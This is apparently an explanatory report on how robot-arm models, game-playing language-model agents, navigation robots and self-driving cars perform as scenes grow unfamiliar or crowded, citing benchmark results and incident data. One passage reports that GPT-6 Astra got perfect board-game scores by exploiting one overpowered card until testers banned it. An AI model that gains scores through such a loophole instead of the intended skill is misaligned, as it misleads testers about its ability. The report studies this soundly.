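When a single physical factor changes, testers can measure how far the new scene is from the training examples. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, define a separate distance for each factor *k* and limit every change to

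dist*ₖ*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ δ*ₖ*,

where *x* is the original and *x*′ the altered version. Raising δ*ₖ* while everything else stays fixed gives a performance curve for that factor. But there is no obvious answer to how many centimetres of displacement equal ten degrees of camera rotation, so different factors can't share an axis.

Counting the changed factors avoids this problem, but it treats a new tablecloth as equal to a new camera position. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted altered tasks into five levels by how often four models solved them. Using those levels to find the shape of the curve is circular, because the same models' accuracy will fall from level to level by construction. Games with new rules usually have no scale, so a tester can say that a game is unfamiliar, but not that it is twice as unfamiliar as another.

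### Robot arms in altered scenes

Both robot studies start from LIBERO, a popular benchmark in which a simulated arm does household tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. They test *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny differences in where the objects start, so a model can score well by repeating memorised movements.

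Zhou and colleagues tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task, changing the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the background. All three models solve most of the standard tasks, but their success rates nearly collapsed when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two never did.

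The experimenters also moved the target object by increasing distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place. The success rate of π0.5, which is larger and had more varied training data, fell to zero at about 0.4 units. If the units are metres, as is usual in such simulators, 0.2 units is about the length of a hand.

Memorisation would explain an abrupt drop like this. An arm that replays a learned movement succeeds as long as the object is close enough to the learned spot for the gripper to close around it, and misses every time beyond that distance. An arm that locates the object by sight should keep succeeding until the object is hidden or out of reach.

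The arms' behaviour supports this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on the empty space where the bottle normally stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm picked up the dressing as usual. This last result is less serious than it looks, because the instruction is redundant when a scene always comes with the same task.

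Fei and colleagues ran a fairer test of whether models follow instructions by asking for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well as with the original instruction on one group of tasks and did significantly worse only on the long tasks.

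#### Which change matters most

Fei and colleagues tested ten models while changing one of seven factors at a time. The table gives success rates for five of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera view | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 1% | 4% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 19% | 32% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 60% | 37% | 82% | 86% | 92% | 77% | 77% |
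| π0 | 94% | 16% | 7% | 61% | 80% | 79% | 79% | 70% |
| π0-fast | 86% | 66% | 25% | 63% | 73% | 68% | 76% | 70% |
| UniVLA | 95% | 4% | 50% | 72% | 59% | 80% | 25% | 34% |

Changing a single factor sometimes caused a collapse, but usually didn't. Eight of the ten models solved at least 80% of the unchanged tasks. Their success rates fell to 20% or below in six of the 56 combinations of model and factor, and four of those six involved the camera. In 32 combinations, the rates fell by less than 25 percentage points.

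Each score combines mild and strong changes, which can hide a sharp drop. For example, the camera's distance ranged from 1% more than normal to double. UniVLA solved so few of the camera cases that it probably failed most of the mild ones too. OpenVLA-OFT's 60% could come from a gradual decline or from a sudden failure partway along the range.

The layout tests measure the effect of crowding separately from the effect of unfamiliar object positions. For five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, adding unfamiliar objects to the table lowered success only slightly. Success fell much further when the target object was in a new place.

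Performance also depends on which cameras the robot has. When the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 60% with a wrist camera, while a version without one scored 17%. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so it gives a familiar close-up even when the main view is new.

#### Two changes at once

To see how changes combine, Fei and colleagues applied six of them to OpenVLA-OFT singly and in pairs, with 2,000 trials each. Suppose one change cuts success to 80% of its normal level and another cuts it to 50%. If the two effects were independent, both together would cut it to 40%. In general, independence predicts

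*s*₁₂ / *s*₀ = (*s*₁ / *s*₀) × (*s*₂ / *s*₀),

where *s*₀ is success with no change, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are success with one change each, and *s*₁₂ is success with both. The model consistently did worse than this. Testing one factor at a time will therefore make a robot look more robust than it will be when the lighting and the camera angle change together. Fei and colleagues didn't test three or more changes, so the shape of the curve beyond two is unknown.

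#### Did the changes make the tasks harder?

Some of these changes, such as blur and a distant camera, also remove information that any system would need. An arm told to fetch a missing bottle has no correct movement, so that case is useful for diagnosis but shouldn't count towards a success rate. Zhou and colleagues also combined two instructions that π0.5 or its rivals might have learned separately, asking for the bowl to be put on the stove and the stove then turned on. The model they tested could do each task alone but consistently failed at both together. The combined task is longer as well as new, but ordinary errors in two reliable steps shouldn't add up to consistent failure.

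Results from newer models help show whether the altered tasks are feasible. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a robot model that solved 87.8% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, 2.1 points more than π0.5, and 98.2% of the original ones. It solved 96% of the cases with a changed starting pose, compared with 46% for the best of Fei and colleagues' ten models. Those cases were clearly solvable, so the earlier failures came from the models. The new model still struggles with changed viewpoints and large rearrangements.

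*RoboSeed* (2026) reports a moderate drop for another recent model, ABot-M0, from 97% on LIBERO to 80% on LIBERO-Plus with no extra training. Its score fell 16 points on the long tasks and 22 on the group with varied goals, so unfamiliar scenes didn't reduce performance more on longer tasks.

More varied training also helps. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, which raised its score on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score rose from 56% to 93% on tests with a changed camera, but only from 22% to 30% on tests with a changed starting pose. The same automated process generated the training and test scenes, so much of the gain may come from making the test more familiar. The result is still useful to a developer who knows which changes to expect, but it is weaker evidence that the robot would cope with kinds of change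 missing from its training.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests language-model agents on turn-based games that come with no instructions. The agent has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation measured human performance using about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat better than typical human play. An earlier baseline used the second-best player, which let one lucky run set the standard, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

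Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models at the time. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July 2026, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 98%.

Smaller models released in the same period still fail ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8%, and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.6% despite getting 82% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of static puzzles. Of the 19 ARC-AGI-3 scores listed from July to November, ten are about 10% or lower, six are above 96%, and three are in between. These scores show a sharp difference between models, but they don't show how any one model's performance changes with novelty, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't gradually change a familiar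 game.

ARC Prize describes an all-or-nothing pattern within games. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Failure in a new game can also come from poor memory. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. In a second setup, the software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in the second. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The games were equally unfamiliar in both setups, so most of the failures in the standard one came from how the model kept track of what it had learned. Song and Cai's simulated agents also lost track of the world state.

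These games also have fixed rules and clear goals. A perfect score shows that a model can learn such rules quickly, but real environments can be much messier.

### Learning a board game by practice

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models improve with practice in an unfamiliar environment by having them repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game. The tested portion had 21 objectives, and the models had the rulebook and could take notes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported no improvement over 30 playthroughs by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

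The models showed some competence when they first played the game, and Epoch AI expected them to beat many beginners. Their main weakness was managing "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds a day. Random play takes 3.5 per round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1, which gave them fewer than eight rounds a day. They also tried few of the possible decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score.

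Giving the models an expert's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so unfamiliarity was probably not the whole problem, although a more specific guide that Epoch AI wrote later helped more. An outside audit, summarised in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, also argued that the setup for notes and memory limited the models' performance.

Newer models have overtaken the July result. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page of Benjamin Ou's reports. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because the test was meant to measure broader learning. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives when given ten playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies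 Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

An agent's first attempts in a new environment may therefore understate what it can do later. A high score can also depend on one feature of the environment, such as the card. A tester can check for this by removing the feature and running the agent again, as Epoch AI did when it banned the card. Several other leading models did not score significantly lower under the ban, because they had never learned to exploit the card.

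### A grid with hidden rules

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) comes closer to varying novelty by degrees. The agent must collect three key fragments on a grid and leave through a door, but sees only the 5 × 5 area around itself. Some squares show the wrong symbol, some moves fail, and special tiles have effects that the agent can discover only by trying them. Every 25 steps the conditions shift, every 50 steps the agent jumps to another square, and after 100 steps its own actions become less reliable.

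With all of this switched on, success in 50 games per grid size was:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The decline is gentle, and with 50 games, a difference of up to about 19 points between two sizes could be due to chance. The table also has no matching games without the disruptions, so it can't show how much harm they did.

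Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then turned off all the disruptions and varied one at a time. More disruption sometimes raised success rates and sometimes lowered them. GPT-5.2 did better with moderate noise than with none, and was nearly perfect when the game moved it every ten steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that disruption can help an agent explore. That is possible, but each point on these curves comes from only five games. In five games, a model with a true success rate of 50% has a more than one in three chance of scoring either 20% or less, or 80% or more.

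Another problem is that the hidden squares change both how unfamiliar the game is and how easy it is. By default, the map contains only two of the three key fragments. The third must come from a hidden square or from one of two special tiles, each of which yields a fragment at most half the time. If each tile works only once and there are no hidden squares, at least a quarter of the games are impossible to win. Hidden squares add chances to find the missing fragment, which may be why some models won more often when more of the map was hidden.

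## Controlled experiments: robots among denser obstacles and crowds

Testers can measure the load on a robot crossing a room directly, by counting obstacles or people or by measuring the gaps between them. Researchers have run thousands of simulated crossings and held five annual competitions with real robots. In simulation, success mostly declines gradually as load increases. The sharpest drops happened on the real courses, but the organisers built only three courses a year, too few to show the shape of the decline.

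### How a robot finds its way

A typical navigation system has three parts. Sensors, usually a laser scanner, measure the distance to obstacles and help estimate the robot's position. A *global planner* finds a route across the map, and a *local planner* turns the next stretch of that route into speed and steering commands. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Dynamics Planning for Robot Navigation*, explain that global planners usually treat the robot as a point that can move in any direction. The local planner then has to deal with the robot's real turning and braking limits.

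The Dynamic Window Approach (DWA), a widely used local planner, samples pairs of speed and turning rate and simulates where each pair would take the robot. It then picks the pair with the best score for clearance, progress and closeness to the route.

Clutter makes all three parts more likely to fail. A scanner with widely spaced readings can miss a narrow gap, and position estimates drift during fast turns. The global planner may choose a passage with a bend the robot can't take. Among close obstacles, most of the moves DWA samples would lead to a collision, so it may miss the few that wouldn't.

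Safety margins can make a robot fail abruptly when a single gap narrows slightly. The Jackal, a four-wheeled robot used in many of these tests, is 43 cm wide. If the software adds 4 cm of padding on each side, the robot needs a gap of 51 cm. It will not enter a 50 cm gap, although it would fit with 3.5 cm to spare on each side. Success drops from nearly certain to zero as the gap narrows from 51 cm to 50 cm, but the average over many courses with different gaps declines gradually.

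A faster robot needs more padding, which closes more of the gaps between obstacles. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team from Inventec settled on 4 cm of padding and a top speed of 0.7 m/s in simulation. With more padding, the robot kept stopping in tight spaces, and with less, it had too little time to brake.

### The BARN courses

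Most of the evidence on fixed obstacles comes from BARN, the Benchmark for Autonomous Robot Navigation, which has 300 simulated courses, each 5 by 5 metres. In *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, Perille, Truong and colleagues (2020) generated the courses by randomly filling 15% to 30% of a grid and then smoothing it. Each round of smoothing fills cells with at least five filled neighbours and empties cells with at most one, so scattered cells merge into clumps.

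The generator discards any course without a route wide enough for the Jackal. This removes the impossible courses, but it also means the densest courses that remain are unusual, because they happened to keep a route open.

Perille and colleagues measured difficulty in five ways along a planned route:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Distance to closest obstacle | Average distance to the nearest obstacle |
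| Average visibility | Average clear distance in eight directions |
| Dispersion | How often the view switches between open and blocked in a full turn |
| Characteristic dimension | Clear distance along the tightest axis |
| Tortuosity | Length of the route divided by the straight-line distance |

A long tunnel has high visibility but little room to turn, so one measure isn't enough. Perille and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from all five measures how many seconds the robot will need per metre. They trained it on 3,000 simulated runs, five on each course with DWA and five with another classical planner, E-Band, which bends a planned path away from obstacles like an elastic band. The network's typical error was about half a second on a five-metre route.

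They then built five new courses from cardboard boxes and ran a real Jackal through them 50 times. Actual times rose almost exactly as predicted. DWA slowed more than E-Band as difficulty increased.

This gradual rise in traversal time doesn't rule out a sharp drop in success. A failed simulated run counted as a 30-second penalty, so one failure in ten runs added only about 0.6 seconds per metre to the average on a five-metre route. The published curve for the 300 simulated courses is even less informative about the shape of the decline, because it plots the courses in order of traversal time and so must rise.

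Few studies report success rates by level of difficulty. *An Unsupervised C-Uniform Trajectory Sampler* (2025) compares planners on an easy, a medium and a hard course. It finds that its new planners do better than the older ones on the medium and hard courses, but three courses are too few to show where success starts to fall or how fast.

### Higher speed in the same clutter

In *Beyond Visibility Limits*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several planners on 100 randomly chosen BARN courses at two speeds. DRL-VO and DRL-NSUO are planners trained by trial and error in simulation.

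| Planner | Success at 0.5 m/s | Success at 1.0 m/s | Collisions at the two speeds | Timeouts at the two speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 55% | 43% | 9%, 26% | 36%, 31% |
| E-Band | 65% | 45% | 8%, 7% | 27%, 48% |
| DRL-VO | 89% | 86% | 8%, 11% | 3%, 3% |
| DRL-NSUO | 94% | 91% | 3%, 4% | 3%, 5% |

With 100 runs at each speed, chance could produce a difference of up to about 14 points, so DWA's 12-point drop in success is weak evidence by itself. The rise in its collisions from 9% to 26% is much harder to explain by chance. At the lower speed, most of DWA's failures were timeouts, which suggests that it often got stuck. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (2026) notes that BARN courses contain places that tend to trap robots, so narrow gaps aren't the only cause of low BARN scores.

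Tan and colleagues' planner, DRL-NSUO, lost only three points. Its training penalises sudden changes in the laser readings, which encourages it to slow down at corners and keep a wider view. Learned planners don't always do this well, though. Another succeeded only 53% of the time at the lower speed and 69% at the higher one, even though it had trained on BARN courses.

Lu and colleagues tested a version of DWA that models the robot's next moves in detail and later ones more roughly. On 225 BARN courses it succeeded 94% of the time at 1.0 m/s, 86% at 1.5 m/s and 74% at 2.0 m/s, and every failure was a collision. The expected number of collisions grew roughly with the square of the speed, as braking distance does. With only three speeds, the match could be a coincidence, but accumulated errors can easily cause a 20-point drop when speed doubles.

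The same experiment included a full navigation system that uses a learned policy to choose how much detail to model. Its success rate fell only from 99.6% at 1.0 m/s to 99.1% at 2.0 m/s, the Jackal's top speed. It slows down in tight places, so these speed limits overstate how fast it drives through the narrowest gaps. Even so, the results show how much the planner matters. DWA succeeded 43% of the time at 1.0 m/s in one study and 94% in the other, where it had a better motion model and the courses were somewhat different.

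Neither study found a critical speed like the one Karaman and Frazzoli proved exists for an endless forest, though averaging over many courses could have hidden abrupt limits on individual courses.

There is less evidence from drones. *Threading the Needle* (2025) describes tests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in a mock warehouse in 2016. Later rounds moved to natural terrain, then added structures and changes in lighting, and finally had drones fly between indoor and outdoor areas. Several conditions changed between rounds, so comparing the rounds can't show how performance varies with clutter or speed alone.

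### Five years of competitions

Since 2022 the BARN organisers have held a yearly competition in which teams write software for the same robot. The software first runs ten times on each of 50 unseen simulated courses. Invited teams then run their software on a real Jackal in three cardboard courses with only a few centimetres of clearance. The official result counts a team's best three of five timed attempts on each course, which leaves out many failures.

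The table combines the 2023 results with those from the organisers' other annual reports: Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2022), Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), and Xiao and colleagues' reports on the 2025 and 2026 competitions. The last column includes the untuned runs the organisers introduced in 2025.

| Year | Best simulation score, as a share of the maximum | Physical winner's official result | Winner's successful attempts on courses 1, 2 and 3 |
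|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 97% | 8 of 9 | No breakdown |
| 2023 | 99.6% | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5, 5 of 5, 3 of 5 |
| 2024 | 95% | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5, 5 of 5, 0 of 5 |
| 2025 | 98% | 7 of 9 | 5 of 5, 3 of 6, 1 of 6 |
| 2026 | 99.5% | 7 of 9 | 2 of 6, 2 of 6, 3 of 6 |

Given its score, the 2026 winner, IN2BOT from Beijing Institute of Technology, failed at most two of its 500 simulated runs. On the physical courses it succeeded in only 7 of 18 attempts. The organisers had made those courses longer and tighter than in earlier years, but real sensors and unfamiliar layouts may also have contributed to the failures. If a planner completes almost every simulated run, testers would need denser simulated courses to find the density at which its performance drops sharply.

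Simulation scores also don't reliably predict which team will do best on a real course. The top simulation entry in 2022 came last in the physical finals, and the team that won the physical competition in 2025 had ranked seventh in simulation.

#### Were the drops on physical courses abrupt?

In 2024 the winning team, LiCS-KI, succeeded in all ten attempts on the first two courses and none of the five on the third. If its chance of success had been the same on every course, the probability of all five failures occurring on a single course would have been only about 1 in 1,000. In 2023 Inventec's robot succeeded in eight of ten attempts on the first two courses and none of five on the third.

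Both robots clearly failed on the third course, but this doesn't establish that a small increase in difficulty causes a sharp drop in performance. The organisers describe the hard courses as tighter or more difficult without giving a measured load, so the step from the second course to the third may have been large. Repeated attempts with the same software on the same course also tend to fail for the same reason.

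A course's difficulty also depends on the team attempting it. In 2024 another team, AIMS, failed every attempt on the second course but succeeded in three of five on the third, where the winner had failed. The organisers suspect a software bug on the second course. To look for a sharp drop in performance, they could build one course and narrow its tightest gap by a centimetre at a time.

#### Why the robots failed

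Most failures in 2022 were collisions, but robots also got stuck in loops, where they would detect an obstacle, turn, back up, drive forward and meet the same obstacle again. Xiao and colleagues also cite delays between sensing and acting, errors in the estimated position, and differences between simulation and reality. The top simulation entry was trained on a smaller robot, and most of its collisions were light grazes along the side.

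Teams repeatedly had trouble with their software's settings. One 2025 team found that its robot risked collisions when the software kept too small a margin around obstacles, and got stuck when the margin was too large. Another team's software may have missed narrow gaps because of sensor noise. In 2026, only one of 12 attempts succeeded before the teams adjusted their software to the course. A robot sent into a new building wouldn't usually have an engineer there to make those adjustments.

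Some of the 2026 failures had nothing to do with obstacles. The second-placed team, EW-Glab, failed all its attempts on the third course, but wireless interference from a nearby event kept it from connecting to its robot for most of the session. Plotting success against course number would make this drop look like an effect of the course.

Learned planners also don't seem to have a consistent advantage. LiCS-KI won in 2024 with a neural network that imitated an earlier winner, but every team in the 2025 and 2026 physical finals used classical methods without machine learning.

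### People and the freezing robot

Moving obstacles are harder because the robot has to predict where they will go. In 2025 LiCS-KI scored 0.46 out of 0.5 on the standard simulated courses but 0.11 on those with moving obstacles, where most other teams scored close to zero. Few teams had designed for moving obstacles, so these scores are weak evidence of what a specialised system could do.

In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem". A robot can predict fairly accurately where a pedestrian will be in half a second, but much less accurately where they will be in three seconds. If it avoids every place where someone might be, the blocked areas grow with this uncertainty until they cover every path, and the robot stops.

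Suppose people are walking towards a robot, evenly spaced across a hall six metres wide. The planner keeps the robot's centre out of a strip one metre wide around each person, and widens the strip by half a metre for every second it looks ahead. Three seconds ahead, each strip is 2.5 metres wide. Two people block five metres and leave some room, but a third person blocks the rest and makes the robot stop, even though there is space to walk through.

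Better predictions of each person separately don't fully solve this, because a dense crowd may have no gap until people move aside. Trautman and Krause instead predicted the robot's and the pedestrians' movements together, assuming that each makes room for the others. The robot can then plan a path through a gap that should open as it approaches, but this is dangerous if someone doesn't move.

A robot can also freeze when its navigation method assumes that pedestrians will cooperate. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) tested ORCA, which assumes that pedestrians and robots share the work of avoiding each other. Collisions stayed low, but the robot often froze, because in a tight crowd there may be no speed and direction that ORCA counts as safe. *HiCrowd* (2026) instead rewards the robot for following the flow of people. It also measures freezing directly, as the share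 of time steps in which the robot's speed is zero. This is useful because a robot can keep its collision rate low by standing still.

Standing still isn't always safe. *TASC* (2026) tested a rule that stops a simulated robot when a collision is less than two seconds away. With ten pedestrians, the collision rate rose to 30.9% because people walked into the stationary robot. These simulated pedestrians react only to what is in front of them and yield weakly, so real people might walk into the robot less often.

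### Success rates as crowds grow

Without the stopping rule, the robot in *TASC* succeeded 93.4% of the time with five pedestrians and 78.8% with ten. If each pedestrian had added the same independent risk, success with ten would have been about 87%. The risk therefore grew faster than the number of pedestrians, but a 15-point drop is still moderate for twice as many pedestrians.

*SNAP* (2026) found a gentler decline in success rate, from 82.0% with 10 pedestrians to 73.2% with 16, in 500 simulated runs at each crowd size. A constant risk per pedestrian predicts 72.8%, so these results don't suggest that the robot's ability broke down. Making pedestrians faster lowered the success rate more than adding pedestrians did. The robot's map reaches only 2.5 metres ahead, and a person walking straight at it covers that distance in about three seconds at 0.8 m/s and half that time at 1.6 m/s. A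 test that varied only the number of pedestrians would miss this weakness.

The choice of score can make a steep decline look gentle. *EvoPlan* (2026) raised the number of pedestrians in a simulated factory from 0 to 50 and concluded that the robot "degrades gracefully". Runs with 10 pedestrians had no collisions, collisions appeared above about 20 pedestrians, and runs with 50 averaged about 2.5 collisions each. If collisions happened independently, a success rate that counted only collision-free runs would have fallen from 100% with 10 pedestrians to about 8% with 50. That fivefold increase in density is too wide a range to call the drop a cliff.

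These factory crowds were sparse, with at most one person per 24 square metres. Zhang and colleagues note that a hospital corridor can reach two people per square metre during a shift change. They list ten earlier learned methods, eight of which were tested at no more than 0.4 people per square metre. For the other two, densities above one person per square metre were reported only in real-world demonstrations.

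Zhang and colleagues trained a robot with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a 3-by-3-metre space, then tested it with up to 21, or 2.3 per square metre. It reached its goal in more than 99% of runs, but in only 86% did it do so without a collision. The other learned methods they tested scored more than 60 percentage points lower on collision-free success.

Their explanation for why learned planners can break down in larger crowds describes a plausible cause of real sharp drops in performance. Many planners have a fixed number of input slots for pedestrians and fill the unused ones with a constant. If a slot was always empty in training, the network never learned to respond to a person there. Normalisation, which rescales each input by how much it varied in training, can also turn the first real value into an extreme one. Performance could then drop as soon as the crowd exceeds the largest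 one in training, even if the extra person is far away.

Zhang and colleagues address this by describing only a fixed number of the nearest people, in order of distance, and summarising the rest of the crowd in a few bounded numbers. Their score of 86% suggests that this works for crowds up to about 1.3 times the largest used in training. The other methods' low scores don't show whether those planners failed abruptly at the edge of their training range or did badly at every density in the test. Testing them with one more pedestrian at a time, from well below the training limit to well above it, would show which happened.

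## Records from public roads: disengagements and driverless incidents

Self-driving cars on public roads meet crowds, roadworks and broken traffic lights that no tester arranged. California has required companies to report on their tests since 2014, but the main published measure doesn't account for how difficult the driving was, so it can't show whether performance falls gradually or abruptly as difficulty increases. Some individual incidents are more informative. In 2025 and 2026, groups of driverless cars run by Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, failed together when one feature of their surroundings changed.

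### What the disengagement reports record

A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to human driving during a test because of a failure or a safety concern. Companies testing in California have had to report each year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how many miles their cars drove, how many disengagements occurred and the circumstances of each one. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They drove about 4.5 million miles the year before, 88% of them with a safety driver, according to the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

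The reports cover only tests on California's public roads, not tests in simulation, on private tracks or in other states. Companies don't have to report disengagements in deployed services, such as Waymo's paid driverless rides, so the reports leave out the driving that affects the public most.

A simple way to score companies is by miles driven per disengagement. For the latest period, theDMV's data give 60,682 miles for Zoox, 19,234 for Waymo and 646 for Nuro, according to *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The group ranks the companies by these scores, but the DMV warns that it didn't design the disengagement reports for comparing companies.

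### Why miles per disengagement can't reveal a cliff

A year earlier, Nuro's cars had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement. They drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements in that first year, and 157,561 miles with 244 in the second. At the first year's rate, the second year would have had about 77 disengagements, so chance can't explain the rise if disengagements happen independently.

The rise could still have several causes. Nuro's software may have gotten worse. The company was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber, so it may have moved its tests to harder streets or switched to a new vehicle. Its safety drivers may have started taking over sooner, or a single fault may have caused many disengagements before engineers fixed it.

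A change of roads could account for the whole drop. Suppose a car averages 5,000 miles per disengagement on quiet roads and 500 on crowded ones. If it drives 16% of its miles on crowded roads, its overall average is about 2,050. If that share rises to 75%, the average falls to about 645, even though the car drives as well as before on each kind of road. The DMV's data include no measure of difficulty that could distinguish this explanation from the others.

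Companies also choose their own routes, which can completely hide a sharp drop in performance. Suppose car A disengages once every 1,000 miles wherever it drives. Car B never disengages on open roads but does so at every construction zone, and it meets one every 1,000 miles. Both score 1,000 miles per disengagement. If the company running car B plans routes around half of the zones, its score doubles to 2,000. Neither score shows that car B would drop to 20 in a city with a construction zone every 20 miles, while car A would stay at 1,000.

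Companies don't all count the same events either, and the California DMV's descriptions of the measure differ. Its announcement describes takeovers because of a technology failure or other concern, while its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its new rules, describes a duty to report any deactivation, including routine ones. A company that counts every routine switch to manual driving will look worse than one that counts only takeovers for safety concerns.

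Measuring miles per disengagement can also change how companies test. When California released its figures for 2019, Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that the measure could make drivers reluctant to turn on the automated system at difficult moments. If a driver steers through a hard junction by hand, that stretch adds no disengagements and no automated miles, so it doesn't affect the score. In the same figures, Apple went from one mile per disengagement to about 118 in a single year, while greatly reducing its testing. Better software, easier roads or a different way of counting could explain the increase.

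#### Splitting disengagements by condition

Companies must describe the weather, traffic and any roadworks in enough detail to explain each disengagement, so researchers can sort the events by cause or location. Claims Journal reported that many disengagements happen in congested urban areas and that fewer happen on highways and in less populated places. This fits the idea that dense surroundings are harder to drive in, but it doesn't show how quickly performance falls as density rises.

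To compare conditions fairly, researchers also need the miles driven in each one. Suppose a company reports 30 disengagements in rain and 70 in dry weather. If 5% of its miles were in rain, disengagements were about eight times as frequent per mile in rain. If half of its miles were in rain, they were less than half as frequent. Finding a threshold also requires records of cars that handled the same conditions without help, because the descriptions cover only the moments when a driver took over.

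### The April 2026 reporting rules

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules, which it summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report several kinds of event, depending on their permit:

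| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| System failures | Cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the automated system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars that get stuck |
| Hard braking | Braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more |
| Notices of noncompliance | Traffic violations for which a police officer issues a notice |
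| Miles travelled | Driving in both tests and deployed service |

The definition of hard braking comes from the DMV's February proposal. Police have been able to issue the notices since July 2026, according to the law firm Covington. Some of the other rules take effect in stages.

These measures are better than the old one because they don't count takeovers made purely as a precaution, and some of the reporting covers driverless cars in paid service. But they still don't record load. Hard-braking reports apply only to tests and exclude roads with speed limits below 35 mph, including many crowded city streets.

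These records can also miss mistakes that the car doesn't detect. A driverless car that treats a closed lane as open may not get stuck, brake hard or crash. Unless an officer issues a notice, the company's figures may show only ordinary miles. Waymo's cars made this kind of mistake in 2026.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. The outage works as a natural experiment because the surroundings changed suddenly while the cars stayed the same. The experiment is imperfect, since traffic was also unusually heavy and the outage disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

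Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some lights were out by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

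Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times, about twice per car on average. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The count includes cars caught in traffic as well as those stopped at dark traffic lights.

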